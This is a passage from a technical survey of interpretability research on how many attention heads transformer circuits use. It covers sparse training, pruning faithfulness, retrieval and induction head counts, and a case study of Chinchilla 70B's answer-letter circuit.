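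Katzy and colleagues hypothesize that several circuits compete to produce each answer. If so, removing a few heads would help by settling the competition, and accuracy would collapse once the last working circuit failed. Zeroing hundreds of heads could also cause the collapse by disrupting the whole model, though removing the same number of random heads caused a more gradual decline.

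## Training models of several sizes to have small circuits

Researchers who train or retrain models can change one thing at a time, which they can't do when comparing released models. A few groups have trained models to use few connections, then measured how much smaller the circuits became at the same level of ability.

### Forcing most weights to zero

A weight is a number that sets how strongly one part of a network influences another. In an ordinary (dense) model, almost no weight is exactly zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every channel (entry) of the residual stream vector. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are zero and each neuron has only a few connections.

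After every training update, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with a dense model and gradually lowers the share of weights kept, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A milder rule allows only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

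The models were trained on Python code. Most had 8 layers, 2,048 residual channels, and attention heads with 16 dimensions, compared with 64 in GPT-2.

### Pruning to a target loss and counting edges

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. One asks whether a string that opened with a double quote should close with a double or a single one. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performs it:

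1. Attach an on/off mask to every node. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single point where a component reads from or writes to a residual channel.
2. Mean-ablate every switched-off node, using averages over the training data.
3. Train the masks to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low.
4. Adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target loss, normally 0.15.

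A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86). Circuit size is the number of edges, where an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes remaining in the circuit. For example, a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another gives three nodes and two edges. Edges in ACDC and EAP-IG are far coarser because they connect whole heads and MLPs.

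The researchers then worked through three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. The quote-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP detect a quote and classify its type, and one attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The other two circuits use two attention heads each. One counts how deeply lists are nested, and the other tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

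The count of one or two heads is very low partly because the researchers trimmed by hand. In the nesting circuit, they left out 11 other attention channels and 48 neurons, and in a few places they rescaled what remained to make up for parts they considered redundant.

### Circuit size at equal pretraining loss

To compare sparse and dense models fairly, Gao and colleagues matched them on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text like its training data. They then pruned both models to a range of target losses. At any target, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's, averaged across tasks. Removing a circuit from an intact sparse model badly damaged performance on the circuit's task, so the circuits passed a test of necessity as well as sufficiency.

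Some of that 16-fold reduction comes from counting edges rather than nodes. Suppose a circuit has 20 nodes that feed 20 others. In a dense model, every pair has a nonzero weight, which makes 400 edges. If each of the first 20 nodes in a sparse model feeds only two of the others, the same 40 nodes have 40 edges, a tenth as many. A 16-fold reduction in edges therefore doesn't mean that the sparse model uses a sixteenth as many neurons or heads.

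A replication that counted nodes suggests the difference isn't only due to the unit used to measure circuit size. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse and dense models on short stories and pruned them on three language tasks. On a pronoun task and a simplified version of IOI, the sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense one at the same task loss. On the third task, distinguishing questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was more modest.

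### Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights

Gao and colleagues varied the total number of weights and the number of nonzero weights separately. They made models larger by widening the residual stream and kept the number of layers constant.

| Total weights | Nonzero weights | Pretraining loss | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Same | Improves | Shrinks |
| Same | More | Improves | Grows |
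| Same | Fewer | Worsens | Shrinks |

The first row contradicts the usual expectation that a bigger model has bigger circuits. This happens because the wider model distributes the same number of connections over more neurons and channels. If 10,000 nonzero weights are shared among 1,000 neurons, each has 10 on average, but among 4,000 neurons each has 2.5. A concept can then have a neuron or channel to itself, so there is less need to spread it over several that also have other functions. The wider model's circuits have fewer edges both because they have fewer nodes and because each node has fewer connections.

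At a fixed total size, adding nonzero weights improves a model's predictions but makes its circuits larger. Widening the model improves this tradeoff, so a larger model can have both better predictions and smaller circuits even with more nonzero weights, as long as their number doesn't grow too much.

Longer training had a different effect. More training data improved the pretraining loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger.

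Gao and colleagues report only edge counts at each size, so these results don't give a trend for attention heads.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, controlled the training conditions even more tightly. They trained 35 small models on children's stories with the same data order and random seed, varying only the width of the MLPs and the number of MLP neurons that can be active at once. When they cut the active neurons from 64 to 8 per layer, the MLPs had to be about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. In the one sparse model they analyzed for circuits, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a prediction, and 14 of 15 test prompts needed fewer than about 50. Their test removes only neurons and keeps all the attention heads running, so it doesn't measure how many heads a prediction needs.

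### How far the pruned circuits can be trusted

Drori's replication also found that pruning can produce small circuits that don't match what the model does. In one test, he changed the pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No model had learned this rule, but pruning still produced a circuit that followed it with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

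In the simplified IOI task, each training sentence contained one male and one female name. A circuit can predict the right pronoun from the first name, as it should, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starts. Many of the circuits used the second rule and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, though the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences.

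Circuit sizes depended heavily on the method. With zero ablation, which Drori used for most of his tests, the pronoun circuit had about 10 nodes, compared with about 100 under mean ablation. The normalisation step before the output, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, also lowered the counts. Pruning shrinks the stream, so this step amplifies whatever is left, and a few nodes that each contribute a little to the right answer can look sufficient. Holding the scaling at its original value made the circuits much larger.

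Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but does not conclude that sparse training fails. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which avoids one of these problems, but they also refitted the scale of the pruned model's output scores, which could help a weak circuit pass. It isn't clear how the flaws affect the 16-fold ratio. If dense models spread an answer over more nodes, amplification would shrink their circuits more than those of sparse models, and the true gap would be wider, but the opposite is also possible. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a pruning method that passes a better test of faithfulness.

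### Sparse attention added after pretraining

A sparse model trained from scratch doesn't inherit the abilities of existing models. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models to use fewer attention connections. Each connection, or "edge", is one token attending to another within one head, which differs from the earlier meanings of "edge".

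Their method puts a gate on every connection. The gate is open with probability σ(q · k), where q and k are the query and key vectors and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A closed gate blocks the connection completely, while ordinary attention always leaves a small amount. Training then solves

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

where τ is a target set close to the original model's loss. While the loss is below the target, the pressure to close gates rises, and when the loss exceeds the target, the pressure eases.

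| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss for the sparse model | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Training time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

In a 64-token text, each head has 2,080 possible connections, and keeping 0.22% of them leaves about five.

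Draye and colleagues then ranked heads by activation patching and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the logit difference. They tested GPT-2 on IOI and the greater-than task, and OLMo-7B on a longer version of IOI and on completing the documentation of a Python function. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. On one prompt that required GPT-2 to copy a sequence of letters, the count fell from 61 heads to 9.

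Training penalised connections directly, so a fall in their number is unsurprising. The fall in the number of heads is more informative because the objective had no term for it. Heads also fell much less than connections did, which supports the suspicion that connection counts exaggerate how much a circuit has shrunk.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Each circuit keeps 90% of its own model's logit difference, so the circuits may not perform the task equally well. For each model, the researchers tried both zero and mean ablation and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. They compared the sparse models with the originals rather than with copies given the same extra training without the penalty, so some of the change could come from the extra training. The method reduced head counts in both GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, but the two models faced different tasks, so the results don't establish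 whether the larger model needs more heads.

### What this implies about dense models

The GPT-2 copying result is the clearest evidence about the cause of large circuits. The two versions had the same architecture, number of heads and starting weights, and nearly the same loss, but one needed 61 heads and the other needed 9, so the task can't have required 61. Standard training rewards good predictions and doesn't penalize using many components, so a model can spread a simple task across many of them. This spreading probably raises head counts in released models a good deal, and some of the differences between models may reflect how much of it their training happened to produce.

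Draye and colleagues compared the top-ranked heads in the original GPT-2 with those in the version given extra training, and found that only 40–50% were the same on IOI and the greater-than task. The extra training had partly reorganised the computation, so the 9-head copying circuit describes the new model and doesn't imply that the original contains one that other methods have missed. An explanation of the original still has to account for many more heads.

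Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how hard it is to tell whether a dense and a sparse model share a circuit. They trained one 416-million-parameter design on short logic proofs, dense and at four levels of sparsity, with three random seeds each. The circuits in the dense models and in those with 75% of their weights at zero had few connections in common, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. The ten top-ranked heads overlapped much more, but largely because many heads had tied scores and a fixed rule broke the ties the same way in both models. The overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random.

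Some evidence suggests that dense and sparse models work alike. The nesting circuit averages over all earlier tokens, so Gao and colleagues predicted that very long lists would dilute the signal and cause errors. The sparse model did make these errors, and so did dense models of similar ability. In another experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a 4-layer dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel and passed the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. This suggests that the two models represent the quote type in related ways, but it doesn't show how many heads the dense model uses to compute it.

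### Limits of scale and cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. The main obstacle is that GPUs reach their full speed by multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. The researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret, and they expect that the method will never produce or fully explain a frontier model. They aim instead for a series of interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, but warn that even in those models, circuits for complex behaviours could be extremely large. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) cautions that the findings are not guaranteed to apply to more capable systems.

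Adding sparse attention to a finished model takes far less compute, but it leaves the MLPs and most other weights dense. Draye and colleagues also tried it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with texts of up to 8,192 tokens. About 0.4% of the connections stayed active, and the model retrieved facts from long texts about as well as a dense copy with the same extra training. They did not measure circuits in that model, and they leave open whether penalising connections from the start of training would give simpler circuits than adding the penalty at the end.

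## Counting heads by what they attend to

Training sparse models and removing heads one after another both take a lot of computation. Researchers can count heads with less by looking at their attention patterns. They pick a known behaviour, score every head by how closely its attention matches it, and count the heads that score above a cut-off. This also works on large models, but the count depends on the cut-off, and a head can show the pattern without contributing to the task.

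### Induction scores and retrieval scores

The induction score measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Yin and Steinhardt gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At each token in the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that came next in the first copy. The score is the average share of attention the head puts on that token, so an average of 60% gives a score of 0.6.

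Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced a score for a looser kind of copying. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question that the sentence answers. They counted a head as copying a token if, as the model wrote that token, the head attended most to a position in the hidden sentence that contained the same token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copied, so a head that copied 9 tokens of a 10-token sentence would score 0.9. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens.

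The retrieval score is all-or-nothing for each token. A head that puts 30% of its attention on the right word gets full credit if no other position receives more, but no credit if the first token of the text receives 31%. This matters because many heads attend mostly to the first token. By Xu's count, such heads make up 43–78% of all heads in three models of about a billion active parameters.

### A near-constant share of retrieval heads

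Wu and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2, Yi, Qwen1.5 and Mistral families. Most had 6 to 34 billion parameters, but Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, was larger. In every model, about 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, their cut-off for a retrieval head. Another 25–52% scored between zero and 0.1, and 45–73% scored zero. They concluded that about 5% of a model's heads are retrieval heads, however many it has.

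If the share of retrieval heads stays constant, their count rises with the total number of heads. At 5%, Llama 2 7B would have 51 retrieval heads out of 1,024, and Llama 2 13B would have 80 out of 1,600. But if the share can vary between 3% and 6%, the count is certain to rise only when the total more than doubles. Between these two Llama models, it could have fallen from 61 (6%) to 48 (3%).

The models tested were also not all independent. Several were fine-tuned or extended versions of others, and their retrieval scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the original model's. The correlation between families was below 0.1. The families also differ in how many heads retrieve reliably. In Llama 2 7B, 12 heads were active in every test, compared with 36 in Yi-6B, a model of similar size.

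When Wu and colleagues masked the top 50 retrieval heads, every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50, while masking 50 random heads did much less damage. Masking 50 was enough even though the models had different numbers of heads, so the number needed to impair retrieval this much may grow more slowly than the number scoring above 0.1. But the smaller models may have needed far fewer than 50.

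### How the cut-off changes the count

The number of heads that count as retrieval heads depends heavily on the cut-off for the retrieval score. If every head with a score above zero counted, the share would be 27–55% instead of 3–6%. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is roughly 280 to 560 heads instead of 31 to 61. Wu and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the cut-off, since they write in the caption to their main figure that less than 5% of heads score above 0.5.

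A later paper, *From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026), used different cut-offs for different models. A cut-off of 0.1 gave 40 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B, or 3.9% of its 1,024 heads. A cut-off of 0.05 gave 79 in Qwen3-8B, or 6.9% of its 1,152. The lower cut-off accounts for part of the difference, so these counts don't show that Qwen3-8B has more retrieval heads by a common standard.

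Ma and Okazaki found that retrieval is concentrated in fewer heads in Llama than in Qwen3. They trained each model to prefer its normal answers to those it gave with its retrieval heads masked. On a benchmark with 128,000-token texts, this raised Llama's score by 2.28 points and Qwen3's by 0.89. In Qwen3, masking random heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads at that length, but worse on shorter texts.

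Other recent work sets the number of retrieval heads in advance. In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to speed up two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on long texts. They ranked heads by how much attention flows between two copies of the same passage and treated the top 15% as retrieval heads. During text generation, these heads could attend to tokens selected from anywhere in the text, while the others could attend only to the first 4 tokens and the most recent 8,192. After brief retraining, the models performed about as well on long texts as before. The top 15% were therefore enough in this setting, though a smaller share might also have been.

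Far fewer heads can be enough for a narrower purpose. *Re³Rank* (2026) scored all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-4B by their attention to the relevant document in a list, then used that attention to rank the documents. Two heads did about as well as any larger number, and using the top 16 made the ranking worse. The strongest heads largely duplicated one another, so using more added little information. This result concerns how many heads a researcher needs to read to find the document, and the model may use many more.

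In some newer designs, it is also unclear which heads to count. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) scored heads for retrieval in a Qwen and a Gemma model, including all 1,152 heads in Qwen but only the 56 with global attention in Gemma. It selected 128 Qwen heads and 6 Gemma heads for further tests, about 11% of the scored heads in each model. Qwen's count is 21 times Gemma's almost entirely because more of its heads were scored.

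Induction counts are just as sensitive. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* estimated a noise level for each model by measuring attention to random positions. The table compares the number of heads above this level with the number above the study's usual cut-off, 50 times an even share of attention:

| Model | Heads in total | Above the noise level | Above 50 times an even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 71 (18.5%) | 11 (2.9%) |
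| Pythia-1B | 128 | 33 (25.8%) | 3 (2.3%) |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 12 (4.7%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 70 (27.3%) | 4 (1.6%) |

OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B have almost the same number of strong induction heads, but OLMoE has nearly six times as many above the noise level. The choice of cut-off can therefore reverse a study's conclusion about whether the two models differ. In the summary of his or her study, Xu claims that a constant 17–19% of heads do specialised work at every size, but Xu limited the claim to models of similar size within one family because of these figures.

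*Architecture, Not Scale* reports that the number of heads with high induction scores grows with model size in Pythia, while Qwen2.5 has fewer such heads, grouped in particular layers. It shows this only in heatmaps, without a cut-off for a high score or a count of the heads.

### Induction heads and function vector heads from 70M to 7B

Even an accurate count of heads may not show a change in what they do for the model. Yin and Steinhardt found such a change when they compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

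Induction heads here are the top 2% of heads when scored by attention pattern, and function vector heads are the top 2% when scored by patching. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But the scores are correlated. In most models, a typical function vector head has a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads.

Yin and Steinhardt tested the heads by mean ablation on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. At first, removing induction heads seemed to hurt accuracy, though less than removing function vector heads did. But in models above 1 billion parameters, most of the loss from removing induction heads came from those that also scored high as function vector heads, because it largely disappeared when the top 2% of function vector heads were kept. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when the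 top induction heads were kept, and the gap between the two effects widened as models grew.

Induction scores barely change with model size. The highest score in each model rises slightly, and the average of the top 2% of heads falls slightly. Some of that fall may occur because the top 2% is a single head in Pythia-70M but about 20 heads in Pythia-6.9B, so the larger model's average includes lower-ranked heads. Heads with a clear induction pattern therefore exist at every size, but counting them would not show that they become less important for learning from examples as models grow.

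Function vector scores don't follow model size either. They are highest in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, which have unusually wide heads, and very low in Pythia-70M and Llama 2 7B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the 70M model may be too small to develop function vector heads. That could explain why induction heads matter about as much as function vector heads in that model, even if its induction heads aren't especially important.

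The result also depends on how in-context learning is measured. Earlier research credited induction heads partly because it used a different measure, comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text and the 50th. By that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger.

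The number of heads counted as induction heads can also change during training even if those heads remain in use. In Pythia, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started with high induction scores and gradually lost them, while no head changed from function vector to induction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a step toward the more complex function vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may still perform induction alongside other functions, which would lower their induction scores.

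### Literal and fuzzy induction

The induction score also misses heads that do something similar to induction without matching exact tokens. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used a visualisation tool to study attention heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, as the standard definition describes, while those in middle layers matched words more loosely, by meaning, sound or position.

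One head, for example, attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. It matched the vowel sound and then copied what followed, as an ordinary induction head does after an exact repeat. Other heads matched translations, opposites such as "hot" and "cold", family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. If larger models have more of these heads, the standard score will miss more induction heads as models grow. Luger and colleagues studied only one model in detail and did not count these heads.

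They also found an early-layer head with three unrelated behaviours. It links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, joins the parts of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one, which helps the model track line width. Separate searches for the three behaviours could each count this head, so adding up their results would overstate the number of heads.

### Heads that show the pattern but do not matter

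Attention determines where a head reads from, but the head's effect also depends on what it writes. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searched for the training examples that lead models to develop induction heads. The search worked better when it used both a head's attention pattern and what the head copies than when it used the attention pattern alone.

Xu's June 2026 study tested directly whether heads with the expected pattern matter. It covered four tasks in Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which all use about a billion parameters per token. For each task, Xu selected the five heads whose attention best fitted what the task seems to require, then mean-ablated them. As a control, Xu removed ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the average for the random sets in brackets:

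| Task and heads removed | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, heads attending to the right name | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| IOI, heads attending to the repeated name | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |
| Greater-than, heads attending to the starting year | −69 (0.0) | −1 (0.0) | −5 (0.0) |
| Next in a sequence, heads attending to the latest item | −38 (−21.0) | −81 (−57.5) | −2 (−21.3) |

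Heads that attend to the correct name in the indirect object identification (IOI) task clearly matter in OLMoE, but Pythia did slightly better without them. Xu attributes this to Pythia computing the answer in earlier layers. Removing Pythia's previous token heads cut accuracy by 82 points, while removing the same kind of head raised it by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE.

The most extreme case was a task in which the model reads where two people live and must name the city where one of them lives. Removing the five Pythia heads that seemed to look up the city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of them alone raised it by 13 to 23 points. Four of the five mainly attended to the first token of the text. When Xu excluded such first-token heads and removed the five best-fitting heads that remained, accuracy fell by 16 points.

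The same correction failed in OLMo 1B. All five heads selected there also attended mainly to the first token, but three helped with the task, one interfered and one made no difference. Removing the five best-fitting heads of other kinds had almost no effect. Xu therefore recommends ablating every selected head individually, which loses much of the speed advantage of counting heads by attention.

Accuracy can also understate how much heads contribute. Removing the greater-than heads in OLMo lowered accuracy by only 1 point, but it cut the model's average preference for valid years over invalid ones from 5.0 to about 3.0.

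The models differ greatly in how much they depend on each type of head, even though they use about the same number of parameters per token. A count of one type of head across different families could therefore track a mechanism that some of the models hardly use. Xu goes further and concludes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model depend mainly on the same type of head to a similar degree. That is somewhat overstated, because previous token heads were the most important type on the city task in both OLMo (−32 points) and OLMoE (−38).

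### What an attention count can establish

An attention count can show how common a pattern is when the score, prompts and cut-off are the same for every model. It can also reduce the number of heads that need slower tests. In five of the models in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a lenient cut-off of twice an even share of attention left only about 21–38% of heads to test.

A head count is more informative about a mechanism when attention is the only way for the relevant information to reach the answer. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case in three Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. Ending the prompt with an empty reasoning block turns reasoning off. The block consists of an opening marker and a closing marker, each followed by a blank line. Prompts with and without the block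 are otherwise identical, so the block can affect the response only through heads that attend to it.

About 90% of heads put less than 1% of their attention on the block, and only a handful put at least 10% there. Zhu and colleagues then blocked this attention in the 5% of heads that attended to the block most. They measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved towards those it makes with reasoning turned on, where 100% would be a complete match:

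| Model | Heads in total | Heads with at least 10% on the block | Heads blocked | Shift towards reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 448 | 5 (1.1%) | 22 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 7 (0.6%) | 58 | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 7 (0.6%) | 58 | 72% |

Blocking this attention in every head gave shifts of 85–90%, so the selected heads account for most of the effect. Blocking it in randomly chosen heads, equal in number to the selected ones, gave 3–6%. The models were given recorded answers in this test, so it doesn't show whether they would have started to reason in full if they had generated their own answers.

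The number of heads above the 10% cut-off grows much more slowly than the total number of heads from the 1.7B model to the 4B model. It doesn't grow from the 4B model to the 8B model, which has the same layout. The exact counts depend on the cut-off. The attention ranks that Zhu and colleagues report for individual heads imply that an 8% cut-off would give at least 7 heads in the 1.7B model, 11 in the 4B model and 8 in the 8B model.

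Zhu and colleagues also used patching to check whether these heads matter. They had trained each model by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems with reasoning turned off, and this training shifted its internal activations towards those of the reasoning mode. They took the output of one head at a time from the trained model and patched it into the original. The leading head alone reproduced 54% of the shift in the 1.7B model, 37% in the 4B and 44% in the 8B. On answers they had not used to rank the heads, the 1.7B figure was 56% and the other two were the same. The effects of different heads are not additive, so these percentages are not shares of a fixed total.

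The three leading heads in each model were all among the 5% that attended most to the block. But only four of these nine heads put at least 10% of their attention there, so the counts of 5, 7 and 7 leave out the other five. In the 8B model, the head that attended most to the block, at 64%, was not among the leading three.

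## Case studies of single models with 66 and 70 billion parameters

Most of the head counts so far come from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, but two older studies each examined one much larger model. In Chinchilla 70B, 32 heads seemed to account for most of a behaviour, while OPT-66B needed about 1,400 heads to keep its performance. Much of this gap comes from how the researchers counted heads.

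### Finding the answer letter in Chinchilla 70B

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a closed model from Google DeepMind with 80 layers of 64 attention heads, or 5,120 in total. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from high school biology to accounting, and chose six topics on which Chinchilla does well. Each prompt lists four answers labelled A to D and ends just before the letter the model has to supply.

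The researchers set aside how the model knows the right answer and asked how it finds the letter that goes with it. They ranked the components as follows:

1. Calculate how much each head and MLP adds directly to the logits of A, B, C and D. Chinchilla rescales the residual stream just before the output. With that scale held fixed, each logit is a sum of separate contributions, so one run per prompt covers all 5,200 components.
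2. Subtract the component's average contribution to the four letters. A head that adds 0.5 to A and 0.1 to each of the others has an average of 0.2, so its net effect on A is 0.3. A head that adds 0.5 to all four letters has a net effect of zero.
3. Average the net effect on the right letter over 128 prompts.

A few components had fairly large effects, and many had small ones. The top 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the summed positive effect. The 32 heads are 0.6% of the model's attention heads.

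Lieberum and colleagues then patched all 45 components at once. They ran the model on one question and replaced the components' outputs with those from a second question, whose correct answer was a different letter. They report that this recovered almost all of the model's performance on the second question.

### Why the 32 heads are mostly the end of the circuit

The ranking measures only what a head adds directly to the output, so a head that affects the output through other heads can score near zero even if the model depends on it. The joint patch also misses such heads, because the patched outputs already contain the results of earlier computation on the second question. Lieberum and colleagues say that this kind of patching finds a cross-section of a circuit rather than all its parts.

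Subtracting the average over the four letters also leaves out heads that make the model answer with a letter rather than something else. The researchers found several such components but did not study them.

When Lieberum and colleagues patched the 45 components one at a time, patching one earlier head, head 18 in layer 24 (L24 H18), changed the answer far more than its small direct effect on the output suggested. This head attends from the end of the prompt to the last token of the right answer's text, and path patching showed that later heads use this information to find the right letter. The researchers call heads of this kind content gatherers.

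The 32 heads include L24 H18 but probably not two other content gatherers, L19 H51 and L26 H20. The researchers note that only two of the 32, L24 H18 and L28 H23, take much information from positions such as the answer texts. They did not look for the heads that recall the relevant facts or compare the answers with the question.

Later work on smaller models supports the view that choosing the letter is a late step. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the chosen answer from the residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. The classifiers could identify the chosen option right after the last option in the prompt. When the researchers shuffled the letters, the classifiers could still identify the chosen option's position at that point, but its new letter became readable only near the end of the prompt. A count of the heads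 that produce the letter therefore leaves out much of the computation that chooses the answer.

The 32 heads may also include some that matter little. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when Lieberum and colleagues patched them individually. On questions where B was right, patching almost any of the 45 components on its own lowered B's score. The researchers had no firm explanation, but they suspected that backup behaviour distorted the results of the single patches.

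### Correct-letter heads and random labels

Lieberum and colleagues most closely studied the correct-letter heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy that letter to the output. One of these, L40 H62, has the largest direct effect of any head. The other output heads attend to all four letters about equally, mostly to one fixed letter, or to the last few tokens of the prompt.

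The researchers guessed that correct-letter heads select the "Nth item in a list". If the second answer is right, the query would match the second label, whatever that label is. They found that three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to reproduce these heads' effect on the answer. In those three dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D form four separate clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron.

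To test the guess, they changed the prompts and patched only the attention of the correct-letter heads:

- Changing the punctuation between answers or removing the opening sentence made little difference.
- With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
- With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, Chinchilla did poorly even without any patching, and the correct-letter heads did not seem to contribute.

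These heads therefore respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the specific letters A to D. The count of 32 applies to Chinchilla answering questions with those labels, and other labels could involve other heads.

Labels also matter in Olmo 7B Instruct, a newer, smaller model with 32 layers. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues patched its residual stream in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024). With the labels A to D, layer 24 largely determined the answer. With random letters as labels, the model first favored A to D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only around layer 29.

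In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found similar heads in models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They studied questions that a model answers correctly until a persuasive passage argues for a wrong option. In each model, restoring one or a few middle-layer heads to their normal output did the most to bring back the right answer. These heads copy whichever option they attend to, and in Llama 3 the main head's outputs also form a tetrahedron. Sun and colleagues treat them as distinct from Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, but in these models too, a small group of heads has a large influence on the final choice.

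### Smaller Chinchilla models could not do the task

A count from a 70-billion-parameter model would say more about scale if there were a matching count from a smaller Chinchilla. Lieberum and colleagues had models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but neither could do the task. They gave each model five solved examples per prompt and scored it both on the letter it chose and on which answer text it found most likely:

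| Model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 25% | 27% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68% | 65% |

Guessing among the four options gives 25% accuracy. The 7B model does somewhat better when it doesn't have to choose a letter, so it has some of the knowledge but can't match an answer to its label. A test that requires no knowledge confirmed this. Its questions only ask which option matches a given word fragment, and only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D, so they could answer with a letter but couldn't pick the correct one.

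A model that performs at chance has no working circuit for the task, so there is nothing to compare with the 32 heads. Counting its heads as zero would make the circuit appear to grow with size, but the data show only that the larger model can do the task and the smaller ones can't.

The smaller models may have failed for reasons other than size. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that they failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, and later results support the idea that training matters. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 1.5B, Olmo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B can all match answers to letters. They also tested copies of Olmo 7B saved during training, all the same size, and found that accuracy on a simple matching task rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

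Researchers could now compare this circuit in small and large models, but the head count for a small model is missing. In Olmo 7B Instruct, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that at most four of the 32 heads in a layer added noticeably to any answer letter, and that a single head was responsible for the effect of layer 24. These figures can't serve as the missing count because the researchers give no total for the whole model and their cut-off differs from the one for Chinchilla.

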